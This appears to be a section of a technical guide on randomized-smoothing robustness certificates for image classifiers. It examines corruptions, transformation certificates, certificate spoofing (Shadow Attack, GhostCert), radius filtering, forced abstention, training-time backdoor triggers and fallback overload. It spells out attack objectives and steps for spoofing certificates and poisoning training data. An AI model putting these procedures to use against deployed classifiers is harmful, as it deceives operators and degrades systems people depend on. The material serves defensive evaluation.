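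Cullen and colleagues likewise argue that a radius of 2 means little by itself, because that distance may include every other sample in one dataset and none in another. They suggest mapping where the samples lie so that users can put a radius in context.

A buyer can start by finding the closest pairs of test images with different true labels. If two such images are a distance D apart, both are certified with the correct labels, and their radii add up to more than D, then the balls overlap. At least one certificate must be false, because g can't return two labels at the same point. For a 4 and a 9 that are 2.83 apart, two equal radii can be no larger than about 1.41. The distances between classes therefore limit the certified accuracy that any classifier can achieve at large radii, however well it is trained.

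### Fog, frost and blur

Weather and camera faults usually move an image far outside its certified ball, so the certificate for a clear image does not apply to a foggy version of it. The system can run CERTIFY again on the foggy image, and the new certificate is as valid as the old, but its radius may be small and its label may be wrong.

Sun, Mehra and colleagues measured this in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021), using CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. They sorted the kinds by spatial frequency, which is high when the damage varies from pixel to pixel and low when it changes slowly across the picture. Random noise, pixelation and JPEG errors are high-frequency, blurs are in the middle, and fog, frost, snow and changes in brightness and contrast are low-frequency.

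The tests covered three ways of training a smoothed classifier, including those of Cohen and colleagues and Salman and colleagues. The average certified radius held up best under high-frequency corruption and fell sharply under low-frequency corruption, by up to 54% between undamaged images and the highest severity. Networks trained to withstand corruption, without any certificate, kept a high accuracy on all three groups of corruption, which shows that the images were still recognisable.

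A second experiment ruled out a peculiarity of that dataset. Sun, Mehra and colleagues added striped patterns to the test images, all of the same L2 length but with stripes of different widths, and certified the results. With narrow stripes the average radius stayed high. With medium and wide stripes it was below 0.3 for all three training methods. A likely reason is that Gaussian noise drowns fine detail first, so a network trained on noisy images comes to rely on broad shapes and shading, which fog and wide stripes alter. (Attackers can exploit large, smooth changes as well.)

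Their remedy, FourierMix, alters the training images at many frequencies and trains the network to give consistent answers. It raised the average certified radius on corrupted images by an average of 18.3% for tests based on CIFAR-10 and 26.3% for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They also warn that the usual collections of corrupted images may favour certain frequencies, so a good score on one may not carry over to other kinds of corruption.

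The tests date from 2021 and cover networks trained directly on noisy images, not the diffusion denoisers used in the best ImageNet results of 2025. A denoiser might remove some of the damage or, if its own training images were sharp and clear, make it worse. A buyer whose cameras work outdoors should ask for certified accuracy on foggy and blurred images from the intended site, because a radius measured on clean test photographs is a poor guide to the radius on those images.

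### Certificates for rotations and other transformations

If an attacker can rotate or darken an image, one response is to certify rotation and darkening directly. Li, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Robust Learning Based on Transformation-Specific Smoothing*, do this by randomising the transformation instead of the pixels. For brightness, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a random brightness shift from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
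2. Apply the same shift to every pixel, run the base classifier, and repeat many times.
3. Estimate the winning label's probability, p_A, from the results.
4. Certify that the label stays the same for every brightness shift smaller than σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The formula is the same, but the radius is now in units of brightness. Suppose σ is 0.1, or about 25 levels, and the lower bound on p_A is 0.989, as for the cat photograph. The certified shift is then 0.229, or 58 levels, compared with three quarters of one level under the L2 certificate. The gain is large because the attacker can change only one number, the brightness shift, whereas an L2 certificate must allow for every possible pattern of 150,528 changes.

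The method needs a property that Li and colleagues call resolvability, which means that two transformations in a row must have the same effect as a single one with a combined setting. For example, brightening by 10 levels and then by 5 is the same as brightening by 15. In a real 8-bit image, this fails once some values reach the maximum of 255, because the file can't store anything higher. A certificate for brightness therefore doesn't automatically cover an overexposed photograph.

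Other kinds of noise work better for other transformations. Blur can only be added, so its setting is never negative. Li and colleagues found that exponential noise, which is also never negative, works better for blur than Gaussian noise. If p_A is 0.989 and both kinds of noise have a standard deviation of 1, the certified setting is 3.82 with exponential noise and 2.29 with Gaussian noise. When p_A is below about 0.7, Gaussian noise gives a slightly larger certified setting. The comparison assumes that the base classifier has the same p_A under both kinds of noise, which a supplier would have to check.

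Rotation is harder to handle because rotating a digital image means calculating new pixel values by interpolating between old ones, so turning it by 10 degrees and then by 5 does not give exactly the same picture as turning it by 15. Li and colleagues therefore examine many closely spaced angles and account for the angles in between by proving a limit on how fast the pixel values can change with the angle. An ordinary L2 certificate can be used as part of this method. If the classifier gives the same label at every sampled angle, with a certified L2 radius greater than the distance to any image in the gaps, the label holds across the whole range of angles.

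*GSmooth* (2022) is one of the methods of this kind that followed *Transformation-Specific Smoothing*. It compares its classifiers with those of Li and colleagues on some of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions and reports better accuracy on most of them. It also presents its certificates as tight because accuracy under attack and corruption was always higher than certified accuracy, but a valid lower bound never exceeds the true accuracy, however loose it is. Only a small gap between the two would be evidence of tightness.

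These certificates have limits that a buyer should check:

- **The certificate covers only the named transformation.** A guarantee for rotations of up to 10 degrees does not cover a rotation of 5 degrees combined with a slight change of contrast, unless the proof includes the combination. Li and colleagues do provide one for brightness together with contrast.
- **The formula must match the physical change.** A blur filter is an approximation to an out-of-focus lens. Sun, Mehra and colleagues made a related point when they noted that these methods certify known kinds of damage, while a deployed system also meets unknown ones.
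- **It belongs to a different smoothed classifier.** A vote over random rotations and a vote over random pixel noise are different programs, even when both use the same f. A supplier who presents one certificate of each kind must say which program runs in production.

### The case for keeping the L2 ball

The main argument for still relying on the L2 ball, despite how little it covers, is that robustness within it is a minimum requirement. A classifier that changes its answer when every pixel moves by less than one level has a fault, whatever else it can do. Ordinary networks have this fault. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues trained a network of the same design on clean images and attacked it with DeepFool, a standard method for finding small alterations that change the label. Its accuracy under attack was well below the accuracy that smoothing could certify.

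The ball also has a precise definition, so two laboratories can agree on whether an image lies inside it, which they could not do for "a realistic amount of fog". It includes every direction of change, whereas a certificate for rotation does not cover the patterns that an attacker could calculate pixel by pixel. Such attacks are easy to construct because they use much the same mathematics as training.

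Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can still improve security, but they object to how suppliers and researchers present it. A user who hears "certified" may assume protection against adversarial examples in general and neglect other safeguards, even though a change of norm or a small rotation is enough to leave the certified region. They call the likely result security theatre and recommend designing certificates around the attacks that a particular application faces.

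That is a good reason to reword certificates, but not to abandon the L2 ball. For the cat photograph, a supplier could state the radius as "1.145 in L2, equivalent to a change of at most 0.75 levels in every pixel value", and add that the guarantee excludes shifts, rotations and recompression that change the image by more than this distance. A buyer could then see whether the guarantee covers the threat they are worried about.

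## Do not take a certificate as evidence that the label is right

The certificate for the cat photograph describes how g behaves near the image CERTIFY received. If someone altered the photograph beforehand, CERTIFY adds its noise to the altered version, and the certified ball is centered on that version. CERTIFY has no access to the original photograph or to the correct label.

Such a certificate still proves something about the original photograph. Call that photograph x, the received image z, and the certified radius R. If the change from x to z was shorter than R, then x lies inside the ball around z, and g gives both images the same label. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe this as the standard way to use a certificate. The system certifies each incoming image, altered or not, and relies on the label if the radius is large enough. But the label is sure to be right only if the change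 was shorter than R and g labels x correctly, and the certificate doesn't prove either condition.

### Wrong labels without an attacker

g can be wrong about a photograph nobody has touched, and CERTIFY may then certify the wrong label. Zargarbashi and colleagues report how many ImageNet photographs got a certificate and how many got one for the right label, which makes it possible to work out the share of certificates that are on wrong labels. The table does this for two base classifiers at sigma 0.5. One is the noise-trained ResNet-50 from 2019. The other is a transformer, a newer type of network, which classifies each noisy copy after a diffusion denoiser has cleaned it.

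| Certified radius at least | ResNet-50: images certified | Certificates on a wrong label | Denoiser and transformer: images certified | Certificates on a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 24% | 91.8% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 17% | 79.0% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 13% | 68.4% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | 10% | 59.8% | 19% |

(ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so a few of the "wrong" ones may be fair descriptions of a picture with two objects in it.)

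At radius 0.25 and above, the newer classifier certifies more correct labels than the ResNet, but it also certifies at least twice as many wrong ones. A likely reason is that the denoiser turns every noisy copy back into nearly the same picture, so the votes are for the same label even when that label is wrong.

For both classifiers, the share of wrong labels falls as the radius grows, so on unaltered photographs a large radius is some evidence that the label is right. It may not be evidence when an attacker could have chosen the image.

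### A classifier that certifies everything

Cullen and colleagues state the general point in Theorem 1 of their 2025 paper. A certificate of a given size may belong to the correct class or an incorrect one, so we cannot tell from its existence alone whether someone has attacked the input.

A classifier could ignore its input and return one fixed class with probability 0.75, whatever the image. At a noise level of sigma = 0.5, with 100,000 noisy copies per image, the CERTIFY algorithm would give every image a radius of about 0.33. On a test set with equal numbers of images from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the label would be right for one image in 1,000. All the certificates would still be true, because the smoothed classifier never changes its answer.

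Papers usually call the radius a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues prefer "nearest class changing example", because the usual wording assumes that the received image is clean and correctly labelled. If the image has been altered and mislabelled, the nearest image with a different label may be the original.

The theorem shows that both cases can occur, but not how often each does. Cullen and colleagues accept that altered images may tend to have smaller radii, since attacks usually leave an image close to a boundary. They call this a heuristic without theoretical backing, and conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a certification method gives. The table shows that this conclusion is too strong for unaltered images. Its truth for altered images depends on whether an attacker can deliberately produce a large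 radius.

### The Shadow Attack

An attacker who wants a "dog" certificate for the cat photograph must change the image by a minimum distance, because certified balls with different labels cannot overlap. If both certificates have radius 1.145, the change must measure at least 2.29. Spread evenly over an ImageNet-sized image, a change of 2.29 alters each colour value by only 1.5 levels.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed how to find such changes. An ordinary attack only has to push one image over the boundary, where the noisy copies still fall on both sides and the vote is close. Their Shadow Attack moves the whole cloud of noisy copies across. It searches for a change δ that minimises

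average over noise of L( f(x + δ + ε), wrong label ) + λ_c C(δ) + λ_tv TV(δ) + λ_s D(δ).

L is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when f gives the wrong label a high probability. The other three terms are penalties that keep the change hard to see, and the λ values are their weights.

C limits the average change in each colour channel, so the picture does not become much lighter, darker or more tinted overall. TV (total variation) measures the roughness of δ by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. When it is low, the change looks like a soft shadow. Adding the same amount to every pixel does not affect TV, so the attack also needs C. D measures how much the change differs between the red, green and blue channels. When it is low, pixels get lighter or darker but keep their hue.

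None of the penalties sets a fixed limit on the L2 length, and a long change can be faint if it is spread over a whole picture. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a wrong label and start with a small random change or none.
2. Add the current δ to the photograph and make 400 noisy copies of the result.
3. Calculate the average loss and the penalties, and adjust δ slightly to reduce their sum.
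4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 300 rounds.
5. Do the same for the other wrong labels and keep the best result.

The attacker needs the network's parameters to calculate the adjustments, which the usual threat model for smoothing already allows.

### Results from 2020

Ghiasi and colleagues tried the attack on images for which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. A version that could change the three colour channels separately always succeeded. A greyscale version, which applies the same pattern to all three channels and so makes D zero, succeeded on 98.5% of the images. In one ImageNet example, the smoothed classifier labelled an attacked image of a black swan "hook".

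They then compared the certified radii of the spoofed images with those of natural ones.

| Dataset and sigma | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, spoofed images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

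At sigma 0.5, a radius of 0.65 requires the classifier to give about 90% of the noisy copies the wrong label, so the attack on CIFAR-10 did far more than change the result of a close vote.

On ImageNet, the spoofed radii were on average nearly 40% smaller than the natural ones at sigma 0.5 and 1.0, and practically equal to them at sigma 0.25. The results at 0.5 and 1.0 contradict Ghiasi and colleagues' summary that spoofed radii are larger on average for the various networks and noise levels. Their ImageNet attack was weaker, because trying all 999 wrong labels would have taken too long and they tried only ten. The smaller radii are therefore poor evidence that large photographs are harder to spoof.

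The number of copies used may also have affected the comparison. At sigma 0.12 the spoofed radii had a standard deviation of only 0.005, which suggests that nearly all had reached the largest radius that number of copies can certify. The same limit would have capped the radii of natural images, so the gaps could be different with 100,000 copies.

Training the base classifier on adversarial examples, as Salman and colleagues do, did not prevent spoofing. On CIFAR-10 at sigma 0.5, it raised the mean radius for natural images to 0.60, but spoofed images still averaged 0.65.

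### Spoofing a deterministic certificate

The attack also works against certification methods that use no noise or voting. CROWN-IBP is a deterministic method that calculates, layer by layer, how much the values inside a network can change when every pixel value changes by up to a set amount. Ghiasi and colleagues adapted the Shadow Attack to it and tested 17 CIFAR-10 networks for changes of up to 2 levels per pixel value and another 17 for changes of up to 8.

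For the larger networks at 8 levels, 28.8% of natural images got a certificate for the right label, and 32.7% of attacked images got one for a wrong label. The rate for attacked images was also higher, on average, for the smaller networks and at 2 levels. (The paper's text gives a success rate of roughly 15% at 2 levels, but its table implies 46% to 50%.) Spoofing is therefore a problem for local robustness certificates in general, and a supplier cannot avoid it by choosing a method with no failure probability.

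The spoofed certificate for the "hook" is true, so there is no error to correct. By contrast, *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* describes a programming error in a deterministic certifier, which approved any input that gave equal scores for all the network's outputs. An attacker could search for an input that made every score zero, and the certifier would then certify it as robust at any distance. Those certificates were false, and correcting the code would prevent them.

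### Other changes that keep the meaning

The Shadow Attack is one of several semantic attacks, which change an image greatly in L2 terms but leave its meaning intact. Ghiasi and colleagues list earlier ones. In 2017 Engstrom and co-authors fooled networks using only rotation and translation, and in 2018 Hosseini and Poovendran altered an image's colours while keeping its brightness constant. When Ghiasi and colleagues used the 2018 method to make an example, the altered picture had no colour left. Other researchers have used image generators to produce natural-looking pictures that a network mislabels.

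In these attacks, the attacker wanted only a wrong label and did not try to control the certified radius, though some of the images might get a certificate by chance, as a foggy photograph might. The Shadow Attack targets the radius by averaging over noisy copies of the image, and an attacker could add the same averaging to a search over rotations or colour shifts. Certifying rotation as well as L2 changes would not show that the label is right, because the new certificate would again describe the received image.

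### Shorter changes and stronger defences

The Shadow Attack's changes are long. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, looked for shorter ones with an attack they call GhostCert. It drops the penalties, sets a fixed limit on the L2 length, and changes only selected parts of the picture:

1. An image segmentation program divides the photograph into regions with natural outlines, such as an animal or a patch of sky.
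2. A second tool maps which areas mattered most to the network's decision.
3. The attack keeps the five regions that overlap most with those areas.
4. It then adjusts the pixels inside them, again using noisy copies, and rescales the change to the permitted length after every step.

In one example, the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack obtained a radius of 1.14 for a wrong label with a change of length 13.28. GhostCert obtained 1.23 for a wrong label with a change of length 4, which is equivalent to changing every colour value in the image by 2.6 levels. The certificates used 1,000 votes and an alpha of 0.001. With those settings, the largest possible radius at sigma 0.5 is 1.23, so if sigma was 0.5 here, every noisy copy got the wrong label.

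For the main tests, Vo and colleagues took 100 correctly labelled and certified ImageNet photographs for each classifier and noise level, with changes of length 2 to 10. They attacked a single ResNet-50, an ensemble of three networks, and DensePure, which puts a diffusion denoiser in front of a transformer. At sigma 0.25, GhostCert's success rate against the ensemble was close to 100%, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. Against DensePure, GhostCert succeeded 30% to 100% of the time, depending on the length allowed, and the Shadow Attack 30% to 65%. For the single network, the spoofed radii were close to or larger than those of the original photographs, including at sigma 0.5 and 1.0, where the Shadow Attack had fallen short in 2020.

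These success rates may be too high. The main text defines success as a wrong label, but the appendix counts every image that the classifier did not certify under its original label, possibly including abstentions. In a separate test on the single network at sigma 0.5, where the attacker needed one particular wrong label, changes of length 2 made the classifier abstain on 84% of images. If the main results include abstentions at a similar rate, many of the "successes" with short changes produced no certificate.

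The results for a chosen label are more reliable, because they count only images certified as that label. Against the ensemble at sigma 0.25, GhostCert's success rate exceeded 80%, while the Shadow Attack's was just over 20%. Getting the chosen label was much harder with more noise. In a small test on 20 images at sigma 0.5, GhostCert obtained it for none with a change of length 2 and for six with a change of length 10. A high sigma therefore gives some practical but unproven protection against an attacker who needs a specific label, though it also lowers the classifier's accuracy.

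Vo and colleagues also describe GhostCert's changes as imperceptible, but their user study only compared its images with the Shadow Attack's. They showed people pairs of altered images, one from each attack, and asked which looked more natural. GhostCert's image received 74% of the votes at length 2 and 62% at length 10. The study did not test whether people would notice the changes or mistake the altered images for untouched photographs.

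### The certificate remains true

Defenders of certification can reply that the guarantee still holds under these attacks. Ghiasi and colleagues themselves call a spoofed certificate "still technically correct", and Vo and colleagues agree. The classifier g does return "hook" everywhere in the ball around the altered swan.

This shows that the theorem is sound, which the attacks do not dispute, but it doesn't help someone who takes the certificate as evidence that the image shows a swan. Even the papers on spoofing loosely describe a certificate as guaranteeing that the input is not an adversarial example of the bounded kind. More exactly, it guarantees that nobody made the input by changing an image with a different g label by less than R. If g was wrong about the original too, the input can be a slightly altered image with a wrong label, and the certificate is still true.

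### The change lies outside the threat model

Another reply is that a certificate covers only changes up to a stated length, and spoofing uses larger ones. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, define an attack as a game in which the attacker submits pairs of original and altered images. A pair counts as a success only if the classifier gives the altered image the intended wrong label and the distance between the images is within a fixed limit. If the limit is 1.145, a change of length 4 does not count, no matter how faint it looks.

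Such rules allow fair comparisons between defences, but a real attacker can exceed the limit without consequence unless another part of the system detects it. The limit also has little to do with what people can see, since brightening the cat photograph by one level exceeds it but is invisible.

The reply does work when something other than the certificate limits the change. Suppose an attacker can overwrite a single colour value in the file and nothing else. Such a change has length at most 1, so a certified radius of 1.145 on the received image proves that the attack did not change g's label. A buyer who relies on this argument should be able to name the limit.

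### Filtering by radius

The most practical response is to reject images with small radii. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) points out that an image exactly on the boundary would have a radius of zero, which would probably prompt a closer look.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, tested this rule on 500 ImageNet photographs. They smoothed a standard ResNet-50 at sigma 0.25, took 512 votes per image, and flagged every image whose certified radius was below a threshold. They used ordinary attacks no longer than the threshold. The table also shows the better of the two detectors they propose for short attacks. It uses the unsmoothed network and flags images whose top score is only slightly above the second-highest.

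| Threshold | Radius rule: attacks flagged | Radius rule: clean images flagged | New detector: attacks flagged | New detector: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34.0% | 17.0% | 99.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.3 | 62.5% | 36.0% | 99.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 51.0% | 99.3% | 32.8% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 53.5% |

This test makes the radius rule look worse than it is, because the system returns f's label and an attack counted as successful if it changed that label. If an attacked image has a radius larger than the change, then by the theorem g gives it the same label as the original. So the attacks that the rule missed changed f's label but not g's, apart from rare false certificates. In a system that returns g's label, the rule would catch essentially every attack that changes the label and is smaller than the threshold.

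The false alarms are a more serious problem. At a threshold of 0.5, the rule rejected half of the clean photographs. At 1.0 it rejected everything, because 512 votes at sigma 0.25 cannot certify a radius much above 0.55. The network was not trained with noise, and this lack of training reduces the radii of clean images. But in a CIFAR-10 test with networks that were trained with noise, the rule still flagged far more clean images than the new detectors did.

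Neither method has any guarantee against spoofing, and the experiments did not include it. Zhang and colleagues explicitly make no claims about attackers who exceed the announced L2 limit. Their detector is designed to flag images close to a decision boundary, but the Shadow Attack and GhostCert push images well away from one, so the detector may be especially likely to miss spoofed images.

We can roughly estimate from the 2020 results how a radius threshold would perform against the Shadow Attack. If we treat the radii as normally distributed, a threshold of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at sigma 0.5 would reject about 14% of the spoofed images and about 55% of the natural ones, which makes it counterproductive. On ImageNet at the same sigma, it would reject about 73% of the spoofed images and 31% of the natural ones. This would be a useful filter against this attack with its ten target labels, but GhostCert's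 spoofed images have larger radii and would pass more often.

A threshold forces the attacker to make a larger change, because the change must be at least the original's radius plus the threshold. For a photograph with a radius of 1.145 and a threshold of 1.5, the minimum is 2.65, or 1.7 levels per colour value, which is still too small for anyone to see.

### Finding evidence about the label

Evidence that a label is right has to come from outside the certificate. A buyer can start with labelled images from the place where the system will run, and ask what share of the labels certified at the chosen threshold are wrong. This figure covers ordinary mistakes but doesn't apply to images that an attacker has selected or altered.

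To test against attackers, the supplier should run a spoofing attack on the production version of g. The report should give the size of the changes both in L2 and in levels per colour value, count certified wrong labels separately from abstentions, and list the certified radii of both spoofed and natural images. Even if the success rate is low, a different attack might still work.

The certificate is more useful if the buyer can get a trusted copy of the original, for example from the camera's storage. The buyer can then measure the distance between the two files. If it is smaller than R, g gives both files the same label, so any alteration did not change the label. Whether that label describes the photograph correctly still depends on g's accuracy.

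## Plan for inputs on which the classifier abstains

A system needs a fallback for images it rejects because their radii are small, and for images on which PREDICT returns no label. Suppose f returns "cat" for 50.01% of the noisy copies of an image and "dog" for the rest. Then g's label is "cat", but a vote over 100 copies puts "dog" ahead almost as often as "cat", and reliably identifying the more common label would take about a billion votes. A program that always returns a label will often contradict g on such an image. PREDICT can keep the probability of this error below alpha only by abstaining when the vote is close.

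### Abstention without an attacker

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues measured how often PREDICT abstains on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with sigma 0.25 and alpha 0.001. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. (A sentence in the paper's appendix gives 4% for 10,000 votes, but the main text and the table both give 1%.) Using 10,000 votes took 15 seconds per image on their hardware, a hundred times as long as using 100.

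With 100 votes, the classifier abstained mostly on images that g mislabels. Raising the number of votes to 10,000 cut abstentions by 11 percentage points, but 4 of those points became correct labels and 7 became wrong ones. A supplier who reduces abstention therefore also removes some protection against ordinary mistakes.

The abstention rate depends on the noise as well as the number of votes. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a smoothed classifier that picks out high-risk patients from medical insurance records. With 1,000 votes, abstention rose from 0.09% at sigma 0.1 to 8.12% at sigma 1.0. With 5,000 votes, it rose from 0.03% to 3.63%.

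Systems that require a minimum radius reject far more inputs. A system that used the noise-trained ResNet-50 tested by Zargarbashi and colleagues and required a radius of 0.5 at sigma 0.5 would send about 45% of ordinary ImageNet photographs to the fallback.

### Forcing abstention inside the certified ball

The certificate for the cat photograph covers g's label, but PREDICT can still abstain. An attacker can therefore force abstentions without leaving the certified ball, as Cohen and colleagues noted.

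In the worst case the theorem allows, a change of length 1.0 lowers the share for "cat" to Φ(2.290 − 1.0/0.5), or about 0.61. With 100 votes and alpha at 0.001, PREDICT needs 67 votes for one label, so it would abstain about 85% of the time, leaving the system without a label for the photograph even though the certificate is still true.

To get 67 votes out of 100 almost every time, "cat" needs a true share of about 0.8. Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84, so the worst-case share stays above 0.8 as long as the change is shorter than

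0.5 × (2.290 − 0.84) ≈ 0.72.

This is the answer-assured radius, the distance within which the production program almost always returns g's label. A buyer can calculate it for any certificate as follows:

1. Find k, the smallest number of votes for one label at which PREDICT answers, given its n and alpha.
2. Choose how often the program may fail to answer, such as once in 1,000 calls. Find q, the true share at which a label gets at least k votes in all but that fraction of calls.
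3. Calculate σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)), using the lower bound for p_A. This equals R − σΦ⁻¹(q).

The next table does this for the cat photograph, allowing one failure in 1,000.

| Votes in PREDICT | Votes needed for one label | True share needed | Answer-assured radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 553 | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 5,166 | 0.53 | 1.10 |
| 100,000 | 50,521 | 0.51 | 1.13 |

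For 1,000 votes or more, the distance lost is close to 8σ/√n, so halving it takes four times as many votes, and no finite number brings it to zero. With 100 votes at σ = 0.5, the loss is 0.42. If the certified radius is smaller than the loss, the program has no assured answer even for the unaltered image.

Like the certified radius, this one is a worst-case figure, so an attacker may need a longer change to force abstention.

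Requiring a minimum certified radius shortens the assured distance much further, because moving an image by some distance can reduce its true certified radius by as much as that distance. If a system accepts only images certified to 0.5, a change of about 0.65 may be enough to get the cat photograph rejected, or about 0.63 after allowing for sampling error in CERTIFY. A stricter threshold protects better against wrong labels but makes it easier to force a rejection.

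### Triggers planted during training

An attacker who can influence training can plant a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a particular mark, instead of searching for a suitable change to each image. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies this attack on systems that try to certify every incoming image and send those that fail to a fallback. The mark is a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the top left corner. Images with the mark lose their certificates, but the system handles other images almost normally, so the usual tests reveal little.

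They considered two levels of access. With direct access, the attacker trains the network and can add a term to the training objective that rewards failed certification on marked images. This could happen when a company buys a finished network from a supplier. With indirect access, the attacker can only add marked images with random labels to the training set, so the network cannot learn a stable answer for marked images. In the main tests, the number of added images equaled 1% of the training set's size.

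The tests used MNIST digits and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The certifiers, auto_LiRPA and DeepPoly, are deterministic and prove that the label stays the same when each pixel value changes by up to a set amount. The table shows some of the auto_LiRPA results. "Provable training" means training designed to make certification succeed.

| Attack and training | Change covered, per value | Marked images certified, no backdoor | Clean images certified, with backdoor | Marked images certified, with backdoor |
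|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, direct | 0.05 | 94.8% | 94.1% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, indirect, ordinary training | 0.02 | 88.3% | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| MNIST, indirect, provable training | 0.02 | 97.2% | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| MNIST, indirect, provable training | 0.05 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 93.6% |
| Traffic signs, indirect, ordinary training | 0.005 | 47.3% | 38.4% | 13.1% |
| Traffic signs, indirect, provable training | 0.005 | 83.0% | 82.2% | 40.8% |

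In the direct attack shown, the network still labelled 98.6% of marked digits correctly, so checking accuracy on marked images would not have exposed the attack. DeepPoly gave nearly the same results as auto_LiRPA on the MNIST networks trained on poisoned data.

According to the paper's abstract, poisoning 1% of the data can reduce certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points, but that drop comes from the direct attack. The largest drop from poisoned data alone was about 85 points, in a separate test that varied the amount of poison. The attack was also weaker on a larger traffic-sign network, where the certified share fell from 20% to 10%.

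The attack in the fourth row was harmful even though the certifier still approved 93.6% of marked images, because the network's accuracy on those images was only 8.8%. The system would rarely have abstained and would instead have returned certified wrong labels, which is worse than an overloaded fallback.

Lorenz and colleagues did not test smoothing, but they thought similar backdoors were likely to work on smoothed classifiers. The size of the mark supports this view. Adding the white square to the black corner of an MNIST image is a change of length 4, eight times the noise level at sigma 0.5, so f could detect the mark in practically every noisy copy. If f had been trained to give unstable answers to marked images, the votes would probably scatter and CERTIFY would abstain. A certificate for the clean image would not rule this out, because a change of length 4 lies outside nearly all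 certified balls.

They also tried three existing defences against backdoors. Removing the least active 75% of the neurons in one layer raised the certified share of marked images from 15.6% to 38.0%, far below the 90.8% for clean images. The other two defences did not detect the backdoor. One of them looks for a single label that the mark pushes every image towards, and random labels do not create that pattern.

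### Attacks at prediction time

Researchers have also studied attackers who can alter only the input. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) defines an underconfidence attack, which makes a model's predictions look unreliable so that people or later software disregard them, but its experiments cover only the opposite attack. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that lower a model's confidence without changing its label, so an operator who watches only for wrong labels would miss them. It reports that these attacks can work even on networks trained to resist attack.

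*Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent demonstration that an attacker can trigger a fallback deliberately. It tests systems in which a small model answers questions about images and passes them to a larger, more expensive model when its confidence is low. The attack adds a patterned border, 16 pixels wide, that reduces the small model's confidence on almost any image. Systems set to pass on a fixed share of ordinary questions, such as 10% or 30%, passed on nearly all of them when the border was added. The same border worked on datasets it was not made for, and compressing the images or adding noise before the small model processed them did not restore normal behaviour.

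The border covers about 14% of the picture, so this attack is far outside any commonly used L2 ball. The confidence scores are also not smoothing votes. For smoothed classifiers, the closest evidence is the 84% abstention rate in one of the GhostCert tests. Abstention was only a by-product in that test, which used a change of length 2, and a shorter change might be enough for an attacker who aimed for abstention.

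Some evaluations hide the problem because they count every abstention as a successful defence. Jin, Zhang and colleagues avoided this in their tests of privacy attacks by making the smoothed classifier always return a label, so that an attack could not fail just because the classifier abstained. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) instead proposes a loss that penalizes abstentions as well as errors. The penalty for abstaining can depend on how far the attacker moved the input, so a supplier can penalize abstention more heavily when an image has barely been altered.

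### What an attacker gains from each fallback

**Human review** is accurate on many images but slow. Lorenz and colleagues give the average cost per input as c_model + a × c_fallback, where a is the abstention rate. Suppose a system handles 10,000 images a day and each review takes 30 seconds. An abstention rate of 1% requires 50 minutes of review a day, and 12% requires 10 hours. If an attacker raised the rate to 85%, reviewers would need 71 hours a day. The backlog would delay everyone, including people whose images nobody altered. One of Lorenz and colleagues' examples is an app store whose reviewers cannot keep up after an attacker hides a trigger in a widely used software library.

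A fallback can be overloaded without any attacker. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and the surge in requests created a backlog. Some late responses added to the congestion, and the company paused its service. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo (2026) reported having about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That is enough when requests are spread out, but an event that affects many cars at once can overwhelm the assistants.

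**A second model** can handle more inputs, but the attacker may prefer its answers. In the *Forced Deferral* tests, one system was set to pass 10% of ordinary questions to a larger model. The attack raised the system's accuracy from 74% to 90%, so the attacker got better answers while the provider paid for the larger model. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) describe a related fraud in which the attacker steers cases to an accomplice, such as a specialist doctor paid per case. They propose training the component that assigns cases so that it resists such manipulation.

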